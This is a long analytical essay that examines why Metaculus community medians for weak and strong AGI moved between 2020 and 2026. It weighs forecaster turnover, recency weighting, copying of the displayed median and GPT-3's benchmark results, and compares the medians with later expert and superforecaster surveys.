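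Commenters differed on why the median had moved. Greg_Colbourn wondered whether forecasters had taken PaLM, a large language model that Google had announced earlier that month, as the equivalent of the still unreleased GPT-4. On that explanation, as on Leong's, the median moved because of progress in AI. AllAmericanBreakfast suspected that hype about the papers, panic on LessWrong and publicity from the blog SlateStarCodex had caused a flood of attention. This commenter didn't know whether the new forecasts were a thoughtful response to the papers or "panic and following the crowd", since no money was at stake, the outcome was distant, and a forecast on this question also signaled membership of a group.

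The weighting formula makes the turnover explanation stronger than these commenters' figures suggest. Judging by the shape of the February 2021 distribution, a move in the median from 2042 to 2036 corresponds to a rise of six or seven percentage points in the chance of arrival by 2042. In a plain average, 70 of the 354 forecasters, or a fifth, could have produced that rise only by averaging about 83%, against 50% for the rest. But if none of the other 284 returned, the newest 70 would have held about 87% of the weight on Metaculus and needed an average of only 57% or 58%. Newcomers with almost the same opinions as the old forecasters could therefore have caused the "massive update".

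But more than half of the fall, four years out of about seven, seems to have come before most of the newcomers. When the question had 298 forecasters, a LessWrong commenter applied the √N rule, which gave about 18 forecasts. Nearly that many had arrived in the past week, and the median had moved from 2043 to 2039. Since 298 lies between 284 and 354, this was almost certainly partway through the same month. At most 14 newcomers had joined by then. They could still have moved the median that far if they were about 12 points more confident than the rest, but so could a similar number of existing forecasters who revised their forecasts. The burst of new people probably explains less of the fall than a comparison of the start and end of the month would suggest.

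Nobody in the discussion reported how many of the existing forecasters had updated. Without that number, the rise from 284 to 354 is evidence that new forecasters could have mattered a great deal, but not of how much they did. Someone answering *What are the numbers in mind for the super short AGI*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, also told readers to account for new forecasters joining after recent developments, but didn't say how much to adjust for them.

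The timing of a shift can't show whether existing forecasters changed their minds or new ones joined, because the same news can cause both. Rethink Priorities' *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?* faced a similar problem in a study of 626 resolved yes-or-no questions. To isolate the effect of having more forecasters, it used only the first quarter of each question's life, because later information could affect the outcome and possibly attract more forecasters. Even if someone had recorded, to the day, a fall in the median right after the GPT-3 demonstrations in the summer of 2020, it would fit either explanation.

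### Copying the visible median

Metaculus hides the community prediction when a question first opens, so that the earliest forecasts don't anchor the later ones. After that, anyone can see it before forecasting. Users have a good reason to copy it, because, as Metaculus points out, it is often better than any individual's prediction. In about August 2020, one commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that people were piling in on the median on some questions. Eli Lifland, in *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting*, doubted that most forecasters on a set of animal welfare questions did more than skim the question and slightly adjust the community forecast.

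The scoring system probably encouraged the habit. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* compared Metaculus with PredictIt, a betting market where someone who spent one second on each of a thousand markets, picking numbers at random, would lose a lot of money. Metaculus's scoring was slightly generous on average, so users could gain points by forecasting on many questions, including ones they knew nothing about. Anthony Aguirre defended the rule, arguing that Metaculus becomes more useful as people make more predictions. The obvious way for a user in a hurry to collect the points is to enter something close to the median. The incentive must have been weaker on AGI questions, whose points might not arrive for decades.

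Newcomers can't start a shift in the community's median date by copying it exactly. Each of them gives a 50% chance of AGI arriving by that date, so the combined distribution still has its median there. The quartiles may move closer together if the newcomers are overconfident.

Copying does slow the next movement, because each new copy adds recent weight to an old opinion. The 21st forecaster on a question gets about 13% of the weight. If 40 people copy the median first, that person is 61st and gets 7%. Partial copying has a similar effect. In the earlier example, newcomers who privately believed 60% moved the aggregate from 30% to 50%. If they had instead entered 45%, halfway between their own belief and the displayed 30%, the aggregate would have reached only 40%. A sudden change in private opinion could therefore look like a slow drift on the graph.

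Copying also makes the number of forecasters a poor guide to the number of independent opinions. If most of the 264 people who joined between early 2020 and March 2022 just took the published median and adjusted it slightly, a few confident people might have set the direction each time. Existing forecasters can copy too. One who returns and moves halfway to the current median is counted as having revised their forecast, but has learned only what other people were saying.

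When AllAmericanBreakfast wrote of "following the crowd" in April 2022, this can't have meant copying the old Metaculus median, since that would have kept the date in the 2040s. The crowd would have to be somewhere else, on LessWrong or in the comments on a popular blog. Metaculus users could all have been imitating opinion there while disagreeing with the median shown on Metaculus.

### What newcomers may know

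A composition effect isn't necessarily an error. When Halperin raised the problem, he said that new forecasters' predictions and existing forecasters' revisions are both informative, and he thought they would be equally informative in a real-money market. A trader who buys heavily on a question for the first time presumably believes the price is wrong, and the price should move whether or not earlier traders have changed their minds.

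The argument still applies to Metaculus, but less strongly. A newcomer to a market has to risk money to move the price, and earlier traders who think the newcomer is wrong can profit by betting the other way. On Metaculus a newcomer can move the aggregate without risking money, and the newest forecasts get the most weight whoever makes them. An earlier forecaster who disagrees can only enter the same number again, and few people will bother to do that each time someone new arrives. So earlier forecasters would do less to offset an influx of badly informed people than traders would in a market.

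Clements offers some evidence on whether newcomers forecast worse, although he studied professional forecasters of the US economy. Newcomers and people about to leave gave less accurate probability distributions for inflation than the regulars did. For economic growth, he found no such difference in the distributions, though the leavers' single-figure forecasts were worse. After he allowed for lasting differences between individuals, the leavers' inflation distributions were no longer clearly worse either. He suggests that experience has more chance to matter in unfamiliar tasks, and drawing a probability curve over two centuries is certainly unfamiliar. But he could check forecasts against published statistics within a year or so, which nobody could do for AGI dates in 2020.

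There's also little reason to treat the first 20 people on the weak AGI question as the standard, since they weren't a random sample of Metaculus users, let alone of people who understood AI. If the next 70 knew more about language models, their arrival improved the forecast, but it would be a mistake to call that a change of mind. More confident people joining Metaculus may be as good a reason to take AGI seriously as existing forecasters becoming more confident. But only a shift among existing forecasters would show that people who had already considered the question found something in 2020 that changed their minds.

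### What would settle it

Separating changes of mind from changes in who was forecasting requires each person's dated forecasts. Metaculus has to store these to calculate scores, and researchers have worked with similar data. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* compares the community prediction with forecasts from selected groups of strong Metaculus forecasters. A commenter asked how much of the result came from recency weighting, since many of the best forecasters might often have stale forecasts. The same issue would arise on the AGI questions.

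An analyst could take everyone who had forecast on the weak AGI question before the GPT-3 paper appeared in late May 2020. For each person, the analyst would compare the chance they gave then to weak AGI arriving by, say, 2050 with the chance they gave at the end of August. The average change is S1 − S0, and the rest of the movement in the aggregate comes from newcomers and changes in the weights.

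Some of the original forecasters won't have returned, so an unchanged number might mean that someone kept the same opinion or that they never came back to update it. Engelberg and colleagues recommend following individuals or, where an aggregate is necessary, a panel with fixed membership. Clements describes their method for handling missing answers, which assumes that the changes among people who didn't answer fell within the range of changes among those who did, and then calculates the highest and lowest possible averages. Suppose that 12 of the 20 original forecasters updated and became ten points more confident on average, with individual changes between −5 and +25. If the other eight had all moved by −5, the average for the whole group would have risen by 4 points. If they had all moved by +25, it would have risen by 16. That range is wide, but it would be enough to reject the idea that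 nobody had revised. Clements cautions that the range may be too narrow if those who don't answer differ systematically from those who do, and people who lose interest in an AGI question may well differ.

More recent surveys have questioned the same people twice, which shows whether they changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on 264 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) who answered the same question in the summer of 2025 and again in April or May 2026. They forecast how large an effect AI would have on society by 2040, on a scale of technological importance that runs up to 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% raised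 their answer by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. The small rise in the average therefore hid many larger changes in opposite directions.

No one appears to have published an analysis of the 2020 and 2021 forecasts on Metaculus's AGI questions that separates forecasters changing their minds from changes in who was forecasting. A LessWrong user's 2023 plot of the strong AGI question shows only the aggregate. Kokotajlo's two early forecasts on the parity question are a rare public example of a revision on Metaculus itself, and he made both before GPT-3.

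A simpler test would use only the number of forecasters on each day. If the median fell during weeks when hardly anybody joined, newcomers can't have caused the fall, and existing users must have revised or at least renewed their forecasts. If the number of forecasters rose sharply in the same weeks, the fall could have come from newcomers, existing users or both. The published accounts don't include even these daily counts for the summer of 2020.

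## Why did the Metaculus forecast fall in 2020 and rise again in 2021?

Forecasters' comments would be the best evidence of why the weak AGI median moved. Anthony's question has 565 comments on Metaculus, but published discussions of the fall don't quote any from May to August 2020. The main test of an explanation is therefore whether it fits the dates and sizes of the movements. Between early 2020 and that August, the probability the community gave to weak AGI before 2050 rose by about 20 or 25 percentage points. Between February and October 2021, the probability it gave to weak AGI before 2047 fell by about 12 points. Turnover among forecasters could have produced either movement by itself, but that would not explain where the newcomers got their opinions.

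### GPT-3 as news about AI in general

GPT-3 might have made forecasters expect faster progress across all of AI, whatever it scored on the question's four tests. The timing of this explanation is slightly awkward. OpenAI's paper appeared on 28 May 2020 "to no fanfare", according to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a retrospective from 2022. Most readers thought it disappointing that a model over 100 times larger than GPT-2 had made only moderate gains on benchmarks. Opinion changed as people saw what the model wrote through the API, and half a year later the paper had won a best-paper award and researchers were explaining that they had expected it all along. (The retrospective's author had argued for scaling early on, and may remember the doubters as more numerous than they were.)

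On this account, GPT-3's reputation grew from July until the end of the year. But the Metaculus median was already at its low of 2032 in August. It was no lower in November, and by February it had risen to 2036. If forecasters had simply followed GPT-3's reputation, the median should have kept falling through the autumn. They may have seen what GPT-3 meant sooner than most AI researchers and finished reacting by August. The known dates are consistent with that, but also with the median having fallen before the GPT-3 paper came out.

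The size of the rise, from 50% to between 70% and 75%, is easier to accept. It multiplies the odds by 2.3 to 3. A forecaster who moved that far because of GPT-3 alone must have thought such a model two or three times as likely to appear by mid-2020 if weak AGI comes before 2050 as if it doesn't. That ratio is reasonable for someone who had expected language models to stop improving with size, but too high for someone who already expected them to keep improving.

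It is less clear that many people reacted so strongly. One LessWrong user, who described a "massive update" after GPT-3 and changed career because of it, assumed at the time that this reaction was fairly typical. Nine months later, the user had concluded that it was an outlier, even among people who might be expected to react similarly. None of the researchers who published their old and new timelines gave GPT-3 as the main reason for a change in 2020. But a handful of strong reactions could have moved the median, because Metaculus weighted the newest forecasts so heavily.

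### GPT-3's results on the question's own tests

GPT-3 had a directly comparable score for only one of the Metaculus criteria, the Winograd criterion. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, gives results for the original 273 Winograd schemas and for Winogrande, the harder dataset that Metaculus named as acceptable. OpenAI tested the model with no worked examples in its input, with one, and with several. The paper compares its scores with those of the best fine-tuned models, which had received extra training on problems of the same kind.

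| | Original Winograd schemas | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, no examples | 88.3% | 70.2% |
| GPT-3, one example | 89.7% | 73.2% |
| GPT-3, several examples | 88.6% | 77.7% |
| Best fine-tuned model | 90.1% | 84.6% |
| Metaculus threshold | 90% | 90% |

GPT-3 answered 245 of the 273 original Winograd schemas correctly, a score of 89.7% and one answer short of 90%. Some of the schemas had turned up in its training data, although OpenAI thought this made little difference. But Metaculus asked for a "robust" version of the challenge, and on Winogrande GPT-3 scored 77.7%, more than 12 points short of 90%. Humans score 94%. Each Winogrande problem has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%. A system that could solve 55% of the problems and guessed the rest would score about the same as GPT-3, but it would need to solve 80% to score 90%.

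GPT-3 also didn't have the top score on either dataset. A fine-tuned version of T5, a Google language model, had already scored 84.6% on Winogrande. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), a survey of attempts at the problem, found that fine-tuned models generally did better than the same models without fine-tuning. A forecaster might have inferred that a fine-tuned GPT-3 would soon pass 90%. But anyone watching this criterion closely had known since before GPT-3 that the threshold was within reach, so that inference gave them little reason to move the date by many years.

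The paper's arithmetic results have some bearing on the SAT criterion. With several examples to learn from, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers perfectly and three-digit numbers with 80% accuracy, but it got only about a quarter of four-digit sums right. It scored 29% on two-digit multiplication and 21% on problems such as 9 × (7 + 5). These results are far from a score of 600 on a full mathematics section, which the system would also have to read from images. A forecaster who cared about trends might have been more impressed by the improvement over the next largest version of the model, which had 13 billion parameters and solved only half of the two-digit sums and less than a tenth of everything harder. GPT-3 did beat the average college applicant on SAT analogy questions, by 65% to 57%, but those were part of the verbal section, and the SAT dropped them in 2005.

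OpenAI also ran an experiment resembling a Turing test. About 80 participants for each model read short news articles and said whether a person or a machine had written them. They were right 86% of the time about articles from a deliberately bad model, but only 52% of the time about GPT-3's, barely better than chance. The articles were about 200 words long and participants couldn't question the author, whereas a judge in the Loebner contest had 25 minutes to do so. The paper mentions factual errors, repetition and non sequiturs as signs of machine writing, and a judge who suspects these can ask questions to look for them.

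GPT-3 had no bearing on the remaining test, Montezuma's Revenge. Because one system had to pass all four tests, weak AGI would arrive only when the last one was passed. If a forecaster expected the language and mathematics tests to be passed by 2040 and the game by 2045, bringing the first date forward to 2030 would leave the forecast at 2045. So GPT-3's scores could justify a large change only for forecasters who considered conversation or mathematics the bottleneck.

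GPT-3 arguably made more progress on the requirement for a "single unified software system" than on any of the thresholds. The best Winograd models were specialists, while the same unmodified GPT-3 could answer Winograd schemas, do arithmetic and write news articles. A forecaster who had thought unification was the main obstacle therefore had good reason to choose an earlier date. Read this way, the explanation is close to the previous one, since GPT-3 counted as news about AI in general mainly because it could do many things without special training. The scores alone are too weak to explain an 18-year change in the forecast.

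### A new question settling down

The fall may be partly due to the small number of forecasters in early 2020, when the median of 2050 came from about 20 people. By August there were, at a guess, roughly 90. Because of how Metaculus weights forecasts, an average of 20 is about as noisy as an unweighted average of 12, and an average of 90 is about as noisy as an unweighted average of 32. The probabilities that individuals gave to weak AGI before 2050 could plausibly have had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, since medians on LessWrong ranged from 2030 to after 2100. If so, and if both groups were random draws from the same population, the difference between their averages would have a standard deviation of about 8 points, and the averages would differ by 20 points or more about 2% of the time. With a standard deviation of 35 points between individuals, they would differ by that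 much about 9% of the time.

Random settling therefore probably doesn't explain the whole fall, although it could easily account for a third of it. The median was also as likely to settle on a later date as an earlier one. The first 20 forecasters may have differed systematically from those who followed, for instance because regular Metaculus users find new questions sooner than people with a special interest in AI, but the effect of that difference would count as turnover rather than random settling.

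General news about GPT-3 remains the best candidate to explain most of the forecast's fall in 2020, because no other development from those months was plausibly large enough. This explanation is still unconfirmed. It would be nearly ruled out if the median was already in the 2030s by mid-May, and the published readings can't exclude that.

### Time passing without AGI

A forecast can move later without any bad news. If a forecaster gives some probability to AGI arriving in the next few months and it doesn't arrive, all of that probability moves to later dates.

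The February 2021 distribution had quartiles of 2029, 2036 and 2059, according to Astral Codex Ten, so we can estimate how much this could have contributed. Suppose 5% of the probability lay in the roughly eight months between then and October. Once those months had passed without AGI, a consistent forecaster would remove that 5% and scale the remaining 95% back up to 100%. Half of 95 is 47.5, so the new median would be the date at which the old curve reached 5 + 47.5 = 52.5%. The old curve rises 25 points in the 23 years from 2036 to 2059. At that average rate, the extra 2.5 points take 2.3 years, which moves the median to about 2038.

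Removing a share x of the probability from the start of the curve moves the median to the point where the old curve stood at (1 + x)/2. The October median was 2047, where the February curve stood at about 62%, so x would have to be 24%. Users had placed a quarter of the probability before 2029, and almost all of that quarter would have had to fall within the eight months from February to October.

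Even 5% is a high estimate for the eight months. In February the community gave weak AGI about a 10% chance of arriving within "a few years". If that means three years, spreading that chance evenly puts only about 2% in the eight months, and the median moves by just one year. Metaculus also doesn't seem to have removed outdated probability automatically, since a LessWrong commenter once noticed that the community prediction included a 4% chance that AGI had *already* been developed. Forecasters had to come back and remove it themselves.

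The rule of thumb that datscilly used on LessWrong gives a similarly small effect. It assumes that a search has a 50% chance of lasting as long again as it already has. Each year without AGI therefore makes the median wait a year longer, and that wait starts a year later, so the median date moves two years later. Over eight months, it moves 16 months later. The passage of time probably accounts for one or two years of the 11-year change between February and October.

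It may have mattered more in the preceding months. If the August 2020 distribution had the same shape as February's but was four years earlier, removing 5% would have moved its median from 2032 to 2034, which is half of the rise by February.

### No visible successor to GPT-3

Eight uneventful months change a forecast more when the forecaster expected something to happen. In April 2022, under *6 year decrease of Metaculus AGI prediction*, Greg_Colbourn asked whether the median had risen to 2047 because OpenAI hadn't announced a GPT-4.

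The LessWrong user who changed career had predicted in July 2020 that GPT-3 would prompt Google, Facebook and similar companies to start projects 100 times larger within months. By the following spring Google had published a model with many times more parameters, but nobody had announced one trained with anything close to 100 times the computation. About halfway through the rise in the Metaculus median, the user conceded that reality had fallen well short of the prediction and that persuading companies to spend the money was evidently harder than it had looked.

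A simple model can estimate how strongly forecasters must have expected a successor for its absence to explain the fall. Suppose they thought they might live in a "fast" world, where weak AGI has a 90% chance of arriving before 2047, or a "slow" one, where it has a 40% chance. The community's forecast of 62% in February then corresponds to a 44% chance of the fast world, and its forecast of 50% in October to a 20% chance, so the odds of the fast world fell by a factor of about three. To explain this drop by itself, the absence of a successor must have been about three times as likely in the slow world as in the fast one. That would be true if, for example, forecasters gave a successor a 70% chance of appearing within those eight months in the fast world and a 10% chance in the slow one.

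Those are strong expectations for so short a period. OpenAI had announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 about 15 months later, so at the same pace the next model was due around August 2021. Forecasters who expected that pace had no reason for disappointment until near the end of the rise, yet the median had already moved four years later by February. The explanation works better for people who expected a successor at any moment. Each month without one would then lower their odds by roughly the same proportion, producing the steady drift that the readings suggest.

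Most people also had little chance to try the large models that laboratories built after GPT-3. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* describes an unusually wide gap in these years between the best AI and the AI that people used, and complains that people still judged the field by poor free translations and automatic captions. It partly blames Covid-19, which took up everyone's attention, and a shortage of graphics chips. In the 2023 discussion under *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, one commenter argued that most people can only tell a system that works from one that was mostly publicity, like IBM's Watson, by using it themselves. Outsiders had been able to try GPT-3 through the API in the summer of 2020. A result described only in a 2021 paper would have had less effect on them, even if it was technically more important.

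The median's fall in the spring of 2022, at about the time Google announced PaLM, also fits this explanation. But many new forecasters arrived during the same weeks, which could also explain the fall. And the 2021 rise would have looked much the same if people had lost interest in GPT-3 as the novelty wore off, rather than waiting for GPT-4. Disappointment after high expectations, with or without a specific model in mind, is the only explanation that fits both the direction and the gradual pace of the rise without depending on turnover among forecasters. Nobody has produced comments or individual forecasts from 2021 that would confirm it.

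### Reading the criteria more closely

Forecasters may also have realised in 2021 that the question was harder than they had assumed. In October 2020, while the median was near its low, commenters on Linch's Effective Altruism Forum post *Some learnings I had from forecasting in 2020* (2020) discussed the question's criteria. One commenter, matthew.vandermerwe, pointed out that the criteria were quite different from the usual meaning of AGI, and that it was unclear how many forecasters had read the "fine print". Another, jacobpfau, suspected that most Metaculus users were used to checking how a question's wording differs from its intent. He considered Montezuma's Revenge an important criterion and thought the question would be far from AGI without it.

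If people excited by GPT-3 had forecast mainly with language in mind, they would have moved to later dates when they noticed the game, the images of exam pages and the unified-system clause. Close reading had the opposite effect on everyone else. The question's text at that time defined "an artificial general intelligence", which suggests something much harder than four tests that a typical graduate could pass. RyanCarey made this point in April 2022 when he described the four tasks as "already almost solved". A forecaster who started from the headline and then read what the tests required should have chosen an earlier date.

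A rise in the median could equally well mean that people were reading the criteria less carefully. In August 2020, LessWrong participants forecast AGI by their own, mostly harder, definitions, and their combined median was 2047, the same as the Metaculus median in October 2021. The match is probably a coincidence, but it shows that forecasters who went by the question's title instead of its criteria could have produced a rise of the right size. Neither explanation can be tested without knowing what the forecasters read.

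The forecast for the strong AGI question is also harder to interpret because the question's criteria changed. On 8 October 2020 jacobpfau wrote that he was helping with Matthew Barnett's "new question" and that it was still open for feedback. If he meant the strong question, people were still discussing its wording more than six weeks after the listed opening date. If the revisions made the question harder, its median could have moved to a later date during 2021 without anyone becoming more pessimistic about AI. A dated history of the wording would settle whether this happened.

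### The puzzle of 2021

The commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* who saw an inverted V in the strong AGI forecasts found the drift towards later dates hard to understand. They remembered 2021 as full of important research showing that larger models kept getting better. The apparent turning point in December 2021 didn't make sense to them either, though one in February 2022 or later would have, because that spring brought impressive systems including PaLM, Gato and the image generator DALL-E 2.

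One reply suggested chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and which was starting to attract attention around then. Another possible cause, which nobody in the discussion mentioned, is Gopher, a language model considerably larger than GPT-3 that DeepMind announced in December 2021. Either could help explain why the forecast changed direction, but neither explains why it had been drifting later until then.

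The person who suggested chain-of-thought also thought the data were too noisy to show in which month the trend turned. That seems right, because the fitted lines were unreliable. When someone in the thread fitted a line to only the forecasts from 2022 onwards, the expected date moved 16 years earlier per year instead of 5.5, and the line predicted AGI on 31 October 2023.

Noise makes the month of the turn uncertain, but the rise still needs explaining, since even the sceptical commenters saw an upward trend before 2022 and the weak median also rose. The rise is less puzzling if forecasters had different expectations. Results that confirm a trend shouldn't move somebody who already believed in it, and they can disappoint somebody who saw a hundredfold increase in size between GPT-2 and GPT-3 and expected another one soon. Opinion was divided enough for both kinds of forecaster to exist. In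 *larger language models may disappoint you*, nost (2021) thought that everyone else was either too impressed by the idea of scaling or not impressed enough. A Metaculus user waiting for GPT-4 could therefore have seen a stall in a year of steady research that a specialist who read the papers would have considered a success.

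## How do the early shifts look beside what came later?

Metaculus users moved both AGI dates sharply earlier again in 2022 and 2023, and this time the dates mostly stayed there. The strong AGI question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, had a median of 29 April 2030 in early December 2026, from about 1,900 forecasters. The latest known median for the weak question is 3 September 2027, shown on Metaculus some time between July and late October 2026. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives both medians for 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

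| Date | Weak AGI median | Strong AGI median | Forecasters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 | up to about 284 (weak) | The Decoder |
| June 2022 | October 2028 | April 2038 | 497 (weak), 239 (strong) | Transpolitica |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | unknown | Hadshar |
| By 18 July 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | 747 (weak) | The Decoder |
| December 2024 | unknown | 2031 | over 1,000 (strong) | 80,000 Hours |
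| Late August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | unknown | 1,674 (weak) | Anthony |
| Early November 2025 | 10 November 2027 | June 2033 | about 1,700 (weak), 1,800 (strong) | Anthony |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | about 1,700 (weak), 1,900 (strong) | Metaculus |
| July to October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | about 1,800 (weak), 1,900 (strong) | Metaculus |
| Early December 2026 | unknown | 29 April 2030 | about 1,900 (strong) | Metaculus |

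### The fall of 2022 and 2023

A Decoder article that the website Lifeboat reposted on 18 July 2023 described its older pair of dates as about a year old. Those dates must come from before the drop of April 2022, so the whole fall took between 12 and 18 months. Much of it came between mid-March and June 2022, when the weak median moved about 14 years earlier, or roughly five years per month. The 2020 fall averaged at least 2.4 years per month, but its exact rate is unknown.

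More than four-fifths of the fall in the forecast on the weak question, and about two-thirds on the strong question, came before ChatGPT's release, although 80,000 Hours credits ChatGPT with shortening many people's estimates.

| | 2020, weak question | 2022–23, weak question | 2022–23, strong question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median date | about 2050 to 2032 | October 2042 to January 2026 | mid-2057 to October 2031 |
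| Years moved | 18 | 17 | 26 |
| Years remaining | 30 to 12 | 20 to 2.5 | 35 to 8 |
| Time taken | at most 7.5 months | 12 to 18 months | 12 to 18 months |
| Forecasters | about 20 at the start, under 285 at the end | up to about 284 at the start, 747 at the end | unknown |
| What followed | five-sixths reversed within 14 months | about a seventh reversed in three years | under a tenth reversed by late 2025, then a new low in 2026 |

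The two falls on the weak question were almost the same size in years, but the first cut the expected wait by a factor of 2.5 and the second by a factor of eight.

The later fall is no better evidence than the early shifts that individuals changed their minds. More than 200 people joined the weak question between mid-March and June 2022, and under Metaculus's weighting they would have held almost all of the weight unless earlier forecasters came back. But the median was more stable after the later fall, even as many more people joined. Another 927 joined between July 2023 and August 2025, more than doubling the total, and the median date moved back by only 15 months. Between August 2020 and October 2021, with fewer than 285 forecasters in all, it had moved back by 15 years.

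### A date that stayed two years away

In July 2023 the median forecast for weak AGI was two and a half years away. It was two years away in November 2025 and still two years away in June 2026. Even consistent forecasters would have postponed their prediction somewhat. Once January 2026 had passed without weak AGI, the earlier half of the July 2023 distribution was ruled out, and its upper quartile became the new median. Nobody seems to have published the quartiles for July 2023. In August 2025 the upper quartile was about three years after the median, and with the same gap in 2023 the new median would have been early 2029. The actual median in the first half of 2026 was earlier than that, so forecasters must have seen something encouraging in the meantime.

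Years are also a poor unit for comparing 2021 with 2026, because the distribution has become much narrower. In February 2021 the middle half of the weak forecast covered 30 years. In the latest reading it covers just over three, from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. Between June 2026 and that reading, the weak median moved earlier by less than ten months. If the probability is spread evenly within each interval, the chance of weak AGI before 23 June 2028 rose from 50% to about 59% over the same period. In 2021 a fairly similar change in probability, about 12 points, moved the median 11 years.

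The strong median moved earlier by nearly three years between June and December 2026, while the displayed number of forecasters stayed at 1,900. New forecasters could still have caused the shift. Metaculus rounds the number, so up to about 100 people could have joined without changing it, and the newest 100 of 1,900 forecasts carry about 70% of the weight.

### Has AI met any of the weak criteria?

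Metaculus has not resolved either question. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, argued in February 2026 that AI had met three of the four criteria for weak AGI. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he said GPT-4.5 had met the Turing test criterion, GPT-3 the Winograd schema criterion and GPT-4 the SAT criterion, leaving only the Atari game.

This was one observer's opinion, and it fits the question's wording only loosely. GPT-3 didn't reach the 90% threshold on either set of Winograd problems. Later models are far stronger, so Mollick may well be right that AI can now do this, but GPT-3 is the wrong example. He also cites three different systems, while the question requires a single one. For any model trained on a large part of the web, it would be hard to check that the training data included fewer than ten SAT exams.

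There is no official answer even on whether the Turing test has been passed. Metaculus' separate question on it, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, was closed and awaiting a ruling in December 2024, with a final forecast of 60% from 791 people.

Montezuma's Revenge looks like much less of an obstacle than it did in 2020. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that in September 2026 the model played through Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game, on its own for $571. But the weak question still requires someone to run the Atari test itself on a system that also meets the other three criteria. People who forecast on it today are partly forecasting whether anyone will take the trouble to run that test, and how strictly Metaculus will judge the result.

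Metaculus could also settle the question with a date already in the past, because the question resolves to the date when the developers first described the system in public. It is therefore too early to call even the median forecast from 2023, which was January 2026, wrong.

### What "held up" can mean

The August 2020 median of 2032 is between four and five years later than the latest weak median, and the October 2021 median of 2047 is more than 19 years later. The 2020 median is closer, but that alone doesn't show that forecasters were right in 2020 and became too cautious in 2021.

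But this only compares old forecasts with new ones, so the result depends on whose new forecasts one picks. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the panel's median date for AGI was 2050 in a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. By that standard, the forecast of 2047 was only three years too early, while the forecast of 2032 was 18 years too early.

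LEAP uses a different definition of AGI, which requires a system to outperform the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times what a human costs. That might explain a good deal of the gap, but a similar gap appeared in 2022 with much closer definitions. In the institute's tournament that year, participants forecast when a single system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems and learn Montezuma's Revenge. Hadshar places these criteria between the weak and strong Metaculus questions in difficulty. The medians for those two questions were 2028 and 2040 at the time, while the tournament's superforecasters gave 2060 and its experts 2046. At least 20 years of the difference between Metaculus and the superforecasters therefore came from who was forecasting or how they made their forecasts. 80,000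 Hours suspects that people who forecast AGI on Metaculus are unusually interested in AI.

The superforecasters' answers weren't a consistent benchmark either. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The definition this time was cheap substitution for human labour or an equally profound transformation. About 26% of them thought AGI was at least 50% likely by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072.

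We can't test these forecasts until the outcome is known, and one outcome won't settle much. Suppose Metaculus rules that weak AGI arrived in 2028. The full distributions for August 2020 and October 2021 are unknown, but we can approximate them by shifting or stretching the February 2021 distribution to match each month's median. Both methods suggest that forecasters in August 2020 gave 2028 about 2.5 times as much probability as forecasters in October 2021 did. The earlier group would deserve the better score, but it could have been lucky, and a ratio of 2.5 from a single event is only modest evidence that it understood AI better.

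### How Metaculus has done on other AI questions

Shorter-term AI questions offer some evidence in the meantime. An early analysis covered all 259 questions that Metaculus listed under AI, most of which were still open. It used the community prediction from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer could become obvious.

Forty-one of the resolved questions were about whether some development would happen by a deadline. The forecasts implied that about 17 or 18 of the developments would happen, and 11 did. If the forecast probabilities had been right and the questions independent, the chance of 11 or fewer would have been about 2.5%. But the questions were surely not independent, since a slow year for AI would affect many of them at once, so the result is weaker evidence against the forecasts than the 2.5% suggests.

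Another 41 questions were about *when* something would happen. Only seven had resolved, six of them earlier than forecast, but questions about developments that come early are the first to resolve. The analyst therefore also checked how many should have resolved by then. Forecasters had given 11 of the questions at least a 25% chance of resolving by that point. Even the lowest reading of their probabilities implies that nearly six of those 11 would resolve, but only four did.

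Both results are weak evidence that Metaculus users expected more progress than occurred. A third group, of 16 questions, asked for a number, such as a benchmark score, and the errors went equally in both directions. Only two of the 16 answers fell within the middle 50% of the forecast distribution, where well-calibrated forecasts would have had about eight. If the questions were independent, so few would fall there by chance only 0.2% of the time, so overconfidence is the best-supported finding of the analysis.

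It is doubtful how far any of this applies to AGI dates. The yes-or-no questions typically lasted 77 days, and none lasted a year. Some developments failed to happen only because nobody had tried, and the same could happen with Montezuma's Revenge. Some questions were also overdue for a ruling. The person who wrote many of them promised to settle up to 40 within weeks, but hadn't done so 18 months later.

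Newer evidence mostly suggests the opposite, that forecasters underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with actual progress in the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a person three hours, with an 80% success rate. It reached that level in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054, but in September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one. Most forecasters were right, however, that the effects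 on GDP and employment would still be small.

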